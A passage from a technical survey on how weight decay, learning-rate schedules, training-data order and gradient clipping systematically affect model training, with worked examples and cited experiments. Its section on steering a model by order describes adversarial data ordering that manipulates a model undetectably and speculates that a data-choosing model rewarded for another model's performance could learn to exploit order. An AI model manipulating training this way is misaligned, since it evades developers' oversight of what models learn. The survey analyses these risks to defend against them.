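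Kosson and colleagues tested whether the benefits of decay come from rotation by removing the decay, keeping each weight vector's length constant and setting its average rotation directly. The middle columns of the table use the same settings apart from λ.

| Task | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Rotation set directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
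| GPT-2 on web text, loss | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

Light tuning raised the vision transformer's accuracy to 72.5% with direct control of rotation. These results are good evidence that controlling rotation is enough to get most of the benefit of weight decay in these networks. They are also evidence that smaller weights alone don't explain the benefit, because the weights in the last column never shrink.

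The equilibrium does not describe every run well. On a translation task, setting the rotation directly reduced the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 34.6 to 20.0. The original decay was too weak to bring the weights near equilibrium during training, so the formula gave a much slower rotation than the original run had. After tuning, the score rose to 34.7. At the settings in the worked example, the squared length closes about 63% of its gap to equilibrium in 17,000 steps, so a short run may end before the formula applies.

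Rotation may also explain why AdamW outperforms Adam with coupled decay. In a ResNet-18, average rotation differed between layers by a factor of about 30 under coupled decay, but was similar across layers under AdamW. Forcing the layers to rotate equally approximately closed the accuracy gap of about half a percentage point. Kosson and colleagues suggest that balanced rotation is the main advantage of AdamW, but this experiment covers only one small image task.

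The equilibrium length depends on η/λ, so it shifts when the learning rate changes during a run. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) tests optimisers that hold this ratio constant by keeping λ proportional to the learning rate, and reports steadier weight and gradient norms than with ordinary decoupled decay.

### A direction that cross-entropy leaves free

A classifier or language model assigns a raw score, or logit, to each possible output and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it has no slope or curvature in this direction.

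Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use this to explain why the average raw score can drift during language-model fine-tuning while the differences between scores hardly grow. They argue informally that optimiser noise can spread the average out and that weight decay can determine which way it moves, but they do not measure decay's contribution separately.

The output layer has one weight vector for each possible output, and under plain SGD only weight decay changes the average of these vectors. For every training example, the gradients of the vectors sum to zero, because the predicted and target probabilities both sum to one. Batch sampling therefore adds no noise to the average, and the effect of decay on it can be calculated exactly. With ηλ = 0.00003, the average falls to 5% of its starting value in 100,000 steps.

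Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradients, so under AdamW they no longer sum to zero, and the average vector can also move for reasons other than weight decay. In either case, shifting all the scores equally does not affect any M that depends only on the model's probabilities. It could affect a monitor that flags unusual inputs by the absolute size of the raw scores, because a threshold set early in training might no longer suit the final model.

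## Learning-rate schedules

Most training runs raise the learning rate from near zero at the start (warm-up) and lower it toward the end (decay). Such a schedule adds no direction of its own. If the parameters followed gradient flow exactly, a varying rate η(t) would give

dθ/dt = −η(t)∇L(θ).

Gradient flow with a time-varying learning rate η becomes ordinary gradient flow if time is measured by the running total of η, so the parameters would follow the same path at a different speed. Decoupled weight decay does not change this under SGD, because η multiplies both the decay term and the gradient term. Schedules matter because other parts of the parameters' motion scale differently with η.

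### How each source scales with the learning rate

Smith and colleagues derived a modified loss for SGD whose correction term moves the parameters by an amount of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate. Label noise causes a drift along a manifold of minimisers that is also of order η² per step. These contributions add up over a run of SGD.

| Source | Growth over the run |
|---|---|
| Descent along the mean gradient | Ση |
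| Decoupled weight decay | λ Ση |
| Drift from finite steps | Ση² |
| Drift from minibatch noise | Ση²/B |
| Typical random displacement, independent draws | √(Ση²/B) |

The third row applies below the edge of stability. At the edge, the push toward lower sharpness is as strong as the component of descent it cancels, so the push grows with Ση.

Schedules with the same number of steps and the same Ση cover the same total distance along the gradient. Linear decay to zero has an average rate of half its peak, so its peak must be twice the constant rate to match a constant schedule. Its average squared rate is a third of its squared peak, so its drift, which is proportional to Ση², is 2² × 1/3 = 4/3 of the drift under a constant rate.

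| Schedule | Average η, relative to peak | Average η², relative to peak² | Drift for equal Ση |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant for 80% of steps, then linear to zero | 0.9 | 0.867 | 1.07 |
| Linear decay to zero | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/2 |

A constant rate produces the least drift for a given distance and number of steps. But with the same peak rate, linear decay covers half the distance of a constant rate and produces a third of the drift.

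These ratios assume that the gradient and the noise covariance stay fixed, but both change in real runs. The ranking can even reverse if the drift starts late. The second half of a linear decay contributes a quarter of Ση but only an eighth of Ση². If a drift began only halfway through the run, for example when the parameters reached the minimiser manifold, linear decay would produce a third as much drift as a constant rate with the same Ση over the whole run.

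The comparison is different for Adam. At given parameter values, Adam's average step is −ηf, where the vector field f includes both the rotation away from the mean gradient and the bias from asymmetric noise. These two effects therefore grow with Ση, and a schedule cannot reduce them relative to descent. The slower drift along a manifold of minimisers is still of order η² per step under Adam, but it depends differently on the noise.

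### Warm-up

A linear warm-up over the first 1% of a run adds about 0.5% as much to Ση, the sum of the learning rates, as a constant full rate would over the whole run. The warm-up mainly affects which region of the loss surface the parameters are in when the full rate begins.

Suppose a network starts with a sharpness of 1,000 and full-batch gradient descent warms up linearly to η = 0.01. The stability limit 2/η falls to 1,000 when η reaches 0.002, a fifth of the way through the warm-up. If the sharpness has not fallen by then, oscillations start to push the parameters toward lower curvature. By the end of the warm-up, the sharpness has to be near or below the final limit of 200.

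*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes two ways sharpness can fall during warm-up. In some networks, it falls naturally early in training, and warm-up mostly gives it time to do so. In others, the rising learning rate repeatedly triggers instabilities that force sharpness down. Only the forced reduction is a systematic effect of the optimiser, because gradient flow would produce the natural one anyway.

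In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) explain the need for warm-up without relying on instability. They find that in common architectures, curvature early in training is bounded by a linear function of the remaining loss. As the loss falls, so does the bound, and the optimiser can safely take longer steps. A warm-up schedule based on this condition has one parameter, and in their experiments on language and vision models it could match a tuned linear warm-up. This supports their account of why early steps need to be short, but it doesn't rule out that instability forces sharpness down in runs that warm up faster.

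### The constant phase and the final decay

Cosine schedules lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run. Warmup-stable-decay schedules hold it constant for most of the run and then lower it quickly. The final decay typically takes about 20% of training, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). The loss stays higher than under a cosine schedule during the constant phase but drops sharply once the decay begins.

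Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by describing the loss landscape as a "river valley". The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and the loss rises steeply on both sides. SGD moves along the river by a distance that grows with the sum of the learning rates, Ση, while minibatch noise keeps the parameters bouncing across the valley. In their theorem, the expected loss is the loss at the corresponding point on the river plus a term proportional to the current learning rate, η. A high rate therefore makes faster progress along the river, but some of that progress doesn't show in the loss until the rate falls.

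The loss 5x² − 0.1z shows the effect. The river runs along z, and x measures the distance from it. Suppose the gradient along x has noise with standard deviation 10, the gradient along z has no noise, and training starts at x = z = 0. After 2,000 steps, the expected losses are approximately as follows.

| Schedule | Change from river progress | Cost of oscillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η = 0.01 | −0.200 | 0.263 | 0.063 |
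| Constant η = 0.001 | −0.020 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| η = 0.01 for 1,800 steps, then linear to zero | −0.190 | 0.050 | −0.140 |

Judged by the loss alone, the high constant rate looks worst, although its parameters have moved furthest along the river.

An unmonitored objective M can change quickly during the decay for the same reason. The oscillation shifts the average value of M, and this shift shrinks as the learning rate falls. Measurements of M in the constant phase may therefore predict its final value poorly. *Through the River* (2025) raises the same problem for the training loss, which can stay nearly flat until the decay starts.

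Decay also lets the parameters enter sharper regions, because it raises 2/η and weakens the penalties proportional to η. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that schedules with decay led to sharper minima than a constant rate. This is consistent with a weaker push toward flat regions.

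### Tests of the river-valley account

Wen and colleagues' theorem for SGD assumes that the river is straight and that no noise acts along it. To test the picture, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly along the line from a checkpoint before the decay to one after it. Both results fit the account, but each line is only one slice through a high-dimensional surface.

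*AMUSE* (2026) cites experiments in which updates restricted to the few steepest directions failed to reduce the training loss, while updates in the remaining, flatter directions still reduced it. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports that a small convolutional network has loss curves and loss-surface features similar to those of language models, so the behaviour is not specific to them.

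However, the sharp drop in loss can also occur on a simple landscape. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) notes that theory for convex losses predicts the precise shape of the loss curve. The two-parameter example above is also convex, and its river is a straight line. So while the drop is good evidence that decay removes oscillation, it is weak evidence that the river curves through a changing landscape.

Wen and colleagues also found that cosine and constant-then-decay schedules can reach similar validation losses in a single run but produce models that differ in later training. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens (word pieces) with each schedule, then continued both models for another 50 billion under each schedule. The model that started with the constant-then-decay schedule ended with the lower loss under both continuations. A single river does not easily explain this,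 because two runs close to the same river would have to be at the same point to have equal losses.

Their most direct evidence on subgroups comes from a synthetic language of cities and residents' names, in which nearly everyone in some cities has the same name and names in other cities vary widely. For a simple model with a separate score for each city and name, the sharpness of a city's loss at the minimum, measured by the trace of its Hessian, is 1 − Σp², where p is the frequency of each name in that city. This is about 0.02 if 99% of residents share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The loss therefore curves less in directions that correspond to more predictable facts.

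Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language with constant and decaying rates. Decay lowered the average loss, and the benefit tended to be larger for cities with more varied names (a rank correlation of 0.388). But the average loss on the predictable cities was slightly higher than under a constant rate, so if M were the loss on those cities, decay would have made M worse. The result fits the theory, since decay reduces movement along flat directions, but the difference was small and the data were artificial.

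### How schedules weight early and late data

The argument that a schedule leaves the path unchanged applies only if the loss function stays the same throughout the run. If the data change during the run, each part of the data moves the parameters only during the steps that use it, in proportion to the sum of η over those steps. A schedule can then change M by giving more or less weight to the data that affect M.

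Under AdamW, weight decay also shrinks the effect of each update during all later steps. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use this to write the final parameters as a weighted sum of past updates. Before weight decay, an update at step i has length proportional to ηᵢ, and the fraction that survives to the end is

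(1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ).

The following values give the weight of an update relative to a full-size step that never decays. They assume λ = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, and ignore warm-up.

| Point in the run | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 22% |
| Halfway | 22% | 34% |
| 90% | 74% | 10% |
| 99% | 97% | 1% |

The latest updates have the most weight when the learning rate is constant. With linear decay, an update's weight peaks about 42% of the way through the run and then falls toward zero.

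These weights measure how much of an update remains in the parameters, not how much it still helps. Bergsma and colleagues therefore evaluated finished models on their own training batches, in the order they were used. The curve of these results shows which batches the model retains best. They predicted its shape from the weights and a correction that discounts early updates. The predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98 for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

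The same view of AdamW gives one reason to decay the learning rate to zero. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) argue that high early rates move the model away from its starting point, while linear decay reduces noise by making the final parameters an average over more updates. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to a tenth of the peak rate. But the low rate at the end of training gives little weight to the last training data.

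### High-quality data in the decay phase

Developers of language models often save their best data for the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest. Bergsma and colleagues tested this practice by training 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture in a different tenth of each run. For all three schedules they tried, the best place for the mixture was where their retention curve was lowest. When the rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place was before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards.

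Learning-rate schedules may also explain a puzzling Llama 3 result. Final training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model took only about three optimiser steps in this phase, while its learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. Such small updates could hardly have changed the model, though it may also have had less to gain.

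Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted the data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, this order gave a much lower validation loss than random order, but decaying the rate removed most of the advantage. They remedied this either by stopping the decay at about a third of the peak rate or by keeping the rate constant and averaging the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

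| Schedule | Random order | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13% | 49.73% |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56% | 50.34% |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94% | 50.95% |

The benchmarks support the interaction less clearly than the validation loss does, because the best combination beats the best conventional one by only 0.39 percentage points and rising quality still helps slightly under cosine decay.

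The strongest evidence comes from more than 250 runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026). Each run continued training a language model on web text and added a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate decayed throughout, adding the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. At a constant rate, saving it for the end was best. In all 19 sweeps over the decay's starting point, the best decay covered only the last 10% to 40% of the steps that used the new data.

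A smaller comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) had a similar result. Three schedules reached almost the same final validation loss when the data mix stayed the same. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score with a constant-then-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score with cosine decay, where the learning rate was already low by that point.

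Changing the batch size can replace some learning-rate changes. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes cutting the batch size when high-quality data arrive, keeping it small for a while, then raising it to suppress noise. On a 15-billion-parameter model, this schedule raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over a constant-then-decay schedule. Cutting the batch size also increases the noise-driven drift. Under SGD at a fixed learning rate and token budget, halving the batch size doubles both the number of steps and the noise variance in each step. This doubles the distance along the gradient but quadruples Ση²/B.

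## The order of the training data

Two training runs with the same examples, learning rate and number of steps can end with different weights if the examples come in a different order. Most of this difference is random when the examples are reshuffled every epoch. It becomes systematic when the order is fixed, as in a curriculum or a sequence of separate tasks.

### Why two gradient steps do not commute

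Let A and B be two batches, or two datasets, with gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the starting point θ. A step on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient by about −ηH_B g_A, so a following step on B ends at

θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³).

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. Subtracting the two results gives

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

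The vector in parentheses is a Lie bracket, which measures how far gradient descent on A's loss and gradient descent on B's loss fail to commute as flows. Swapping the two steps leaves the result unchanged to first order in η, and the curvature of the losses causes the remaining difference.

The losses A = ½x² and B = ½(x − 1)² give a simple check. Both have curvature 1, with minima at 0 and 1, and the bracket is x − (x − 1) = 1 everywhere. Starting at x = 0 with η = 0.1, a step on A changes nothing, and a step on B then moves x to 0.1. In the opposite order, B moves x to 0.1 and A moves it back to 0.09. The gap is exactly η² = 0.01 because quadratics have no higher-order terms.

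In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) made the same check on small image networks. The measured gap was within 1% of the prediction at η = 0.01 and up to 12% off at η = 0.1.

For an unmonitored objective M, the final values of M under the two orders differ by about η² ∇M·(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) derives this when M is the loss on a third dataset. The sign of the product predicts which order leaves M lower.

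### Fresh shuffles and fixed orders

The two orders give results on opposite sides of their average, each differing from it by half the bracket. If every epoch draws a new order, the bracket is equally likely to shift the result in either direction. Averaging over shuffles cancels it and leaves only the penalty on gradient differences that Smith and colleagues derived.

A fixed batch order has the same effect on the updates every epoch, but with only two batches that effect doesn't accumulate, because BABA… is ABAB… with an extra B step at the start. In the quadratic example, the two runs settle to end-of-epoch values of 0.526 and 0.474, but each run passes through both values every epoch.

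The order of just three batches can have a lasting effect on training. If batches A, B and C have the losses x, xz and −x(1 + z), the losses sum to zero everywhere, so full-batch gradient descent never moves the parameters x and z. With one step per batch at learning rate η, each epoch in the order A, B, C multiplies z by exactly 1 − η², while the order A, C, B multiplies z + 1 by the same factor. At η = 0.1, z therefore approaches 0 in the first order and −1 in the second, and its distance to that value halves in about 69 epochs.

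| Order within each epoch | Where z settles |
|---|---|
| A, B, C every time | 0 |
| A, C, B every time | −1 |
| New shuffle every time | Around −0.5, with a typical spread of 0.035 |

If M depends on z, a fixed order determines the final value of z, while shuffling leaves z near the middle with some noise. Only the cyclic order matters here, so starting the first cycle at B or C leads to the same z.

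A curriculum presents the training data in a fixed order, such as easy examples before hard ones, and the optimiser usually goes through it once. Training on separate tasks in turn is an extreme version, in which all of one dataset comes before any of the next. In both cases, averaging over repeated runs with fresh random draws within each stage would not remove the effect of the order.

### Optimiser memory

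The order of the training data affects plain SGD only through curvature, but it can affect an optimiser with memory even without curvature. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that memory of a fixed length generally raises the effect from order η² to order η.

The reason is that momentum applies each gradient gradually. By the end of a window of K steps, a gradient that arrived at step r has delivered only the fraction

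1 − β^(K − r + 1)

of its full effect. With β = 0.9 and K = 16, this fraction falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. The weights are the same to three decimals for AdamW once it has already taken 100 steps. If two gradients swap places, they also swap weights, and the endpoint changes by an amount proportional to η even if the loss has no curvature.

Sweeney tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. After some training on mathematics and code, he copied the model and its optimiser state. He then replayed the same set of 16-step orderings from this copy at several learning rates η and measured the variance of the endpoints at each rate. The variance should grow as η² if the order effect is proportional to η, and as η⁴ if the effect is proportional to η².

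| Optimiser | Expected power of η | Measured power of η |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4 | 4.00 |
| Momentum with fixed β | 2 | 2.00 |
| AdamW | 2 | 1.83 |

Momentum therefore changes the scaling even without Adam's rescaling of coordinates. Lowering η by a factor of 10 reduces the typical effect of data order 100-fold under plain SGD but only 10-fold with momentum.

A control experiment moved β closer to 1 as η fell, so that the memory covered a constant amount of training time rather than a constant number of steps. In theory, this should flatten the position weights and restore the SGD scaling. In a sweep over the language models Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measured power was 3.94 with the matched memory, 3.83 for SGD and 1.20 for AdamW. The AdamW figure is low partly because each learning rate had its own warm-up and so reached a different state. Correcting for measured differences between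 the gradients raised it to 1.86. Together with the replay, these results are good evidence that the memory's fixed length in steps causes the first-order effect.

The position weights also predicted which orderings would end higher or lower. In four AdamW experiments with 64 orderings each, the correlation between predicted and measured results ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. However, the measured differences were only about 60% to 80% as large as the theory predicted.

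### How long the first-order effect lasts

These comparisons stop at the end of a short window, when part of each gradient's effect is still in the momentum buffer. If training continues for another 16 steps, then by the weight formula each original gradient has had between 0.833 and 0.966 of its full effect, and the spread is less than a fifth of what it was at the end of the window. After a few dozen more steps, it is negligible.

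The quadratic example shows that comparing two data orders at the end of a window can be misleading. With an averaged momentum buffer that starts empty, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, one step on each loss moves x from 0 to 0.01 in the order A, B and to 0.0189 in the order B, A. The second run has moved farther only because its buffer has had longer to act on B's gradient. If all later gradients are zero, the remaining momentum carries the runs to 0.1 and 0.099, respectively, so the gap shrinks and changes sign.

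Sweeney's coefficients for swapping the two halves of a window are consistent with this. The first-order difference equals 2.9 full steps in a window of 16 steps and levels off at 9 in a window of 256, because only the last few gradients are incomplete. Over the same range, the largest coefficient in the curvature correction grows about 1,300-fold. Curvature therefore matters much more than the position weights for long blocks of data.

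AdamW's denominators are another source of first-order effects, and these can last longer. Early gradients change the denominators by which AdamW divides later gradients, so the order of the data can change how far a gradient moves the weights in total. These effects are usually small over short windows. In 192 measurements on models of up to 14 billion parameters, holding the denominators fixed changed the predicted first-order effect by a median of about 4%.

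Sweeney also finds that, over many windows, the effects diffuse with fresh shuffling but drift with a repeated order if the contributions still present at the end of the run have a non-zero average. Momentum's delayed contributions cannot meet this condition on their own, because later steps complete them, so lasting drift has to come from curvature or AdamW's denominators. The analysis also assumes that an early window's effect on later ones fades fast enough, which may not hold in real training.

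### Noise between shuffle seeds

A random seed usually sets the shuffle, so two runs with different seeds differ even if everything else is identical. Sweeney measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. He ran each mixture 25 times with different shuffles, then compared the loss on held-out text for every pair of runs, one from each mixture.

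| Learning rate | Mean loss difference between mixtures | Standard deviation between shuffles | Pairs that contradict the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest rate, a researcher who ran each mixture once would have picked the wrong one almost half the time. Fixing the seed makes the comparison repeatable but no more accurate, because another seed could reverse the result.

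A standard test with 5% significance and 80% power needs about 15.7(σ/Δ)² shuffles per mixture, where σ is the standard deviation between shuffles and Δ is the true difference. If the measured differences are the true ones, the three rows need about 8, 65 and 174 shuffles per mixture. The 25 available were enough only for the first row, so the reversal of the mean at the highest learning rate may be noise.

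The loss differences in this experiment are very small, and shuffle noise is unlikely to reverse a large one. The experiment measures only the total effect of shuffling over 512 steps, not how much came from optimiser memory and how much from curvature.

### A fixed order in a trained network

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that order has a systematic effect. LeDoux trained a small transformer with AdamW to add two numbers modulo 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all those possible. The runs differed only in the order of these examples.

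| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder modulo 99, same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy after 487 epochs |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| New random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer, same every epoch | About 0.01%, the level of chance |

The network's internal representation also depended on the order. Networks that learn modular addition often represent numbers as combinations of waves. Under the order based on remainders modulo 99, the strongest wave in all six of LeDoux's runs had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. Each run had different starting weights and a different sample of pairs. No single example contains a spacing of 99, so this is strong evidence that the fixed order affected the weights in a consistent way.

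The evidence about accuracy is weaker. All six runs with a fixed random order learned the task, as did five of six with the remainder-based order, but LeDoux ran the fresh-shuffle and sorted-by-answer conditions only once each. A fixed order also keeps the same 256 examples together in a batch every epoch, while fresh shuffling regroups them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of batch order from that of batch composition. Sorting by answer changes the composition especially strongly, because each batch then covers only eight or nine of the 9,973 possible answers.

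The benefit was also much smaller when the training data were less sparse. For addition modulo 97, with about 26% of all pairs in the training set, every order except sorting by answer led to full learning. With weight decay of 0.1, both fixed orders needed 230 epochs on average, compared with 253 for fresh shuffles. With weight decay of 0.01, a fixed random order needed 1,206 epochs and fresh shuffles needed 1,776. Modular arithmetic may be an unusually favourable case. LeDoux notes that almost any fixed order of the numbers contains periodic patterns useful for this task, which need not be true of language or images.

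LeDoux also argues that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient accumulated in an epoch. To estimate this, he ran three shuffled epochs from the same weights, averaged their gradients, and attributed everything orthogonal to that average to order. The share was similar under fresh shuffling (87%) and the successful fixed orders (83% to 84%), so it measures how much order matters within an epoch, not whether the effect is systematic. LeDoux also reports an average cosine of about 0.4 between the order component and the rest of the gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the two being orthogonal by definition.

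### Predicting which order transfers better

When training has separate stages, the bracket can predict which order is better before either is run. To test this, Sweeney chose two source datasets and a target, computed the bracket at the starting weights, and checked the sign of its product with the target's gradient. He then trained in both orders and compared the loss on the target. Both orders used the same minibatches, which kept sampling noise out of the comparison.

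With one step per source, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases for instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and 98.9% for training on human preferences. With 20 steps per source, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, respectively. In a separate set of 1,020 Llama trials, accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps and 65.3% at 50 steps; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the language-model tests trained only 1% to 2% of the parameters, all in the final layer, but a test that trained the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B still reached 80.9%.

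The two quadratics show why longer stages are harder to predict. If the optimiser takes K steps on each loss, swapping the stages reverses the order of K² pairs of steps. The leading term therefore becomes K²η² times the bracket, but the real gap cannot keep growing at that rate.

| Steps on each loss, η = 0.1 | Real gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 25 |

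After 50 steps, each run is close to the minimum of the loss it trained on last, and those minima are 1 apart. The prediction still has the correct sign here because the bracket is constant. In a network, the gradients and Hessians change during training, so even the sign can become wrong.

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) also shows that the bracket leaves a recognisable trace in the weights. Sweeney took two language models trained on the same two sources in opposite orders and projected the difference between their weights onto the bracket. The projection correctly identified which model was trained in which order in 92% of cases across four models. But each model had taken only one SGD step per source, and the trace fades with further training.

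In the same work, the effect on the loss is concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. In one 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the training weight of the ten tokens with the largest predicted effects closed a median of 32% of the loss gap between the two orders. Doing the same for equally common tokens with predicted effects near zero made almost no difference. A small change in the average loss can therefore hide a larger change in how the model handles particular tokens.

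### Forgetting an earlier task

A network that learns task A and then task B often gets worse at A. This can happen even when every step during the second stage follows B's gradient exactly. Those steps depart only from the mean gradient over both tasks.

Kwapong found that forgetting of A almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two training orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. He points out that this match is nearly guaranteed by construction, because a network that learns A last ends near A's minimum. The harder question is whether the bracket can predict forgetting early in the second stage.

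To test this without keeping A's data, Kwapong stored A's gradient and the 20 leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its Hessian when training on A finished. He used them to estimate the length of the bracket during the first 20 of about 370 to 470 steps on B. He compared this estimate with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds up how far each weight has moved, counting weights that mattered for A more heavily. The table shows rank correlations with final forgetting under plain SGD.

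| Setting | Bracket | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetting, A well learned | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Fast forgetting, A well learned | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Slow forgetting, A half learned | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fast forgetting, A half learned | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The bracket worked best when forgetting was slow and accuracy fell by about 1% on average. In the fast setting, where the tasks shared outputs, the weights quickly moved so far that the stored information no longer described A's loss near their new values. Recomputing the bracket from A's data raised the correlation on two of the three datasets, from 0.40 to 0.69 and from 0.46 to 0.81.

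The failure on half-learned tasks has a different cause. In those networks, A's remaining gradient in the slow setting was 94% as long as B's, compared with 4% to 7% in the well-learned cases. Training on B can then damage A at first order by moving the weights up A's gradient. The bracket doesn't measure that damage because it is a second-order quantity. When Kwapong used the same images but gave the network features from a pretrained model, the network learned A well, and the correlation in the slow setting rose from −0.12 to 0.76.

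The predictions were also weaker for longer sequences. With five tasks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.68 when forgetting was slow and between −0.03 and 0.30 when it was fast. On two of the three datasets with slow forgetting, a direct estimate of the rise in A's loss, made from the same stored information, did better than the bracket.

These results support using the bracket as a warning sign of forgetting in some small networks, but not as a general theory of forgetting. The bracket is derived for one small step on each task, and it can fail when the stages are long, even if the learning rate is low. Its length has no direction, so it can rank the expected damage but not predict whether a particular M will rise or fall.

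### Steering a model by order

If the order of the data systematically affects M, someone who controls the order can influence M without changing any example. LeDoux cites 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues as a demonstration that adversarial ordering alone can degrade or manipulate a model's behaviour. Inspecting the examples individually would not reveal the manipulation, because each one is legitimate and the dataset as a whole is unchanged.

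A data order that degrades a model is easier to notice than one that steers it. When LeDoux sorted the training data by answer, even training accuracy stayed at chance, which any developer would see. In his successful runs, the order changed the frequencies inside the network while accuracy looked excellent. Those runs are closer to the case of an unmonitored objective, although the frequencies did no harm.

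LeDoux argues that such influence could also arise without an attacker. If one model chooses the training data for another and is rewarded for the second model's performance, the first might learn to exploit the order of the data without anyone intending it. Some orders speed up learning, so the argument is plausible, but his experiments don't test it because none included a model that chose the order.

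As a safeguard, he proposes letting an independent random process set the order. In the three-batch example, this removes the choice between z = 0 and z = −1 and leaves only a small spread around the middle. Randomizing is harder when the order is part of the design, as in a curriculum or when safety training follows other fine-tuning. In those cases, developers can train a second copy with the stages reversed and compare M, but with only one run in each order, shuffle noise could still explain a small difference.

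## Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient g that is longer than a threshold c:

clip(g, c) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

Developers use gradient clipping to stop an unusually long gradient from moving the parameters too far, or to limit the influence of any one example in private training. Clipping removes more from long gradients than from short ones. If the long gradients tend to point in a particular direction, the average update points less in that direction, and the error does not cancel out over fresh batches.

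### Clipping batches and clipping examples

Most neural-network training clips the gradient of the whole batch, which can shorten it but doesn't change its direction. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before averaging, which can change the direction of the batch gradient.

Suppose a batch contains four common examples with gradient (1, 0) and one rare example with gradient (0, 10), and the threshold is 1. To first order, a step with learning rate η changes the losses as follows.

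| Method | Batch gradient used | Change in loss, common example | Change in loss, rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.8, 2) | −0.8η | −20η |
| Clip the whole batch | (0.37, 0.93) | −0.37η | −9.3η |
| Clip each example | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8η | −2η |

Clipping the batch gradient slows progress on both kinds of example by the same factor, which a higher learning rate could undo, whereas clipping each example's gradient separately slows progress only on the rare kind, by a factor of ten.

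Whole-batch clipping can still bias the average over many batches. If w = min(1, c/‖g‖) is the factor that multiplies a batch gradient g, the average clipped gradient is

E[wg] = E[w] G + Cov(w, g).

The first term is parallel to the mean gradient G. The second turns the average away from G if long batch gradients tend to point in a different direction from the others. Larger batches reduce this bias because their gradients vary less. They don't reduce the bias from clipping each example's gradient, because that clipping happens before averaging.

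### Symmetric and skewed gradients

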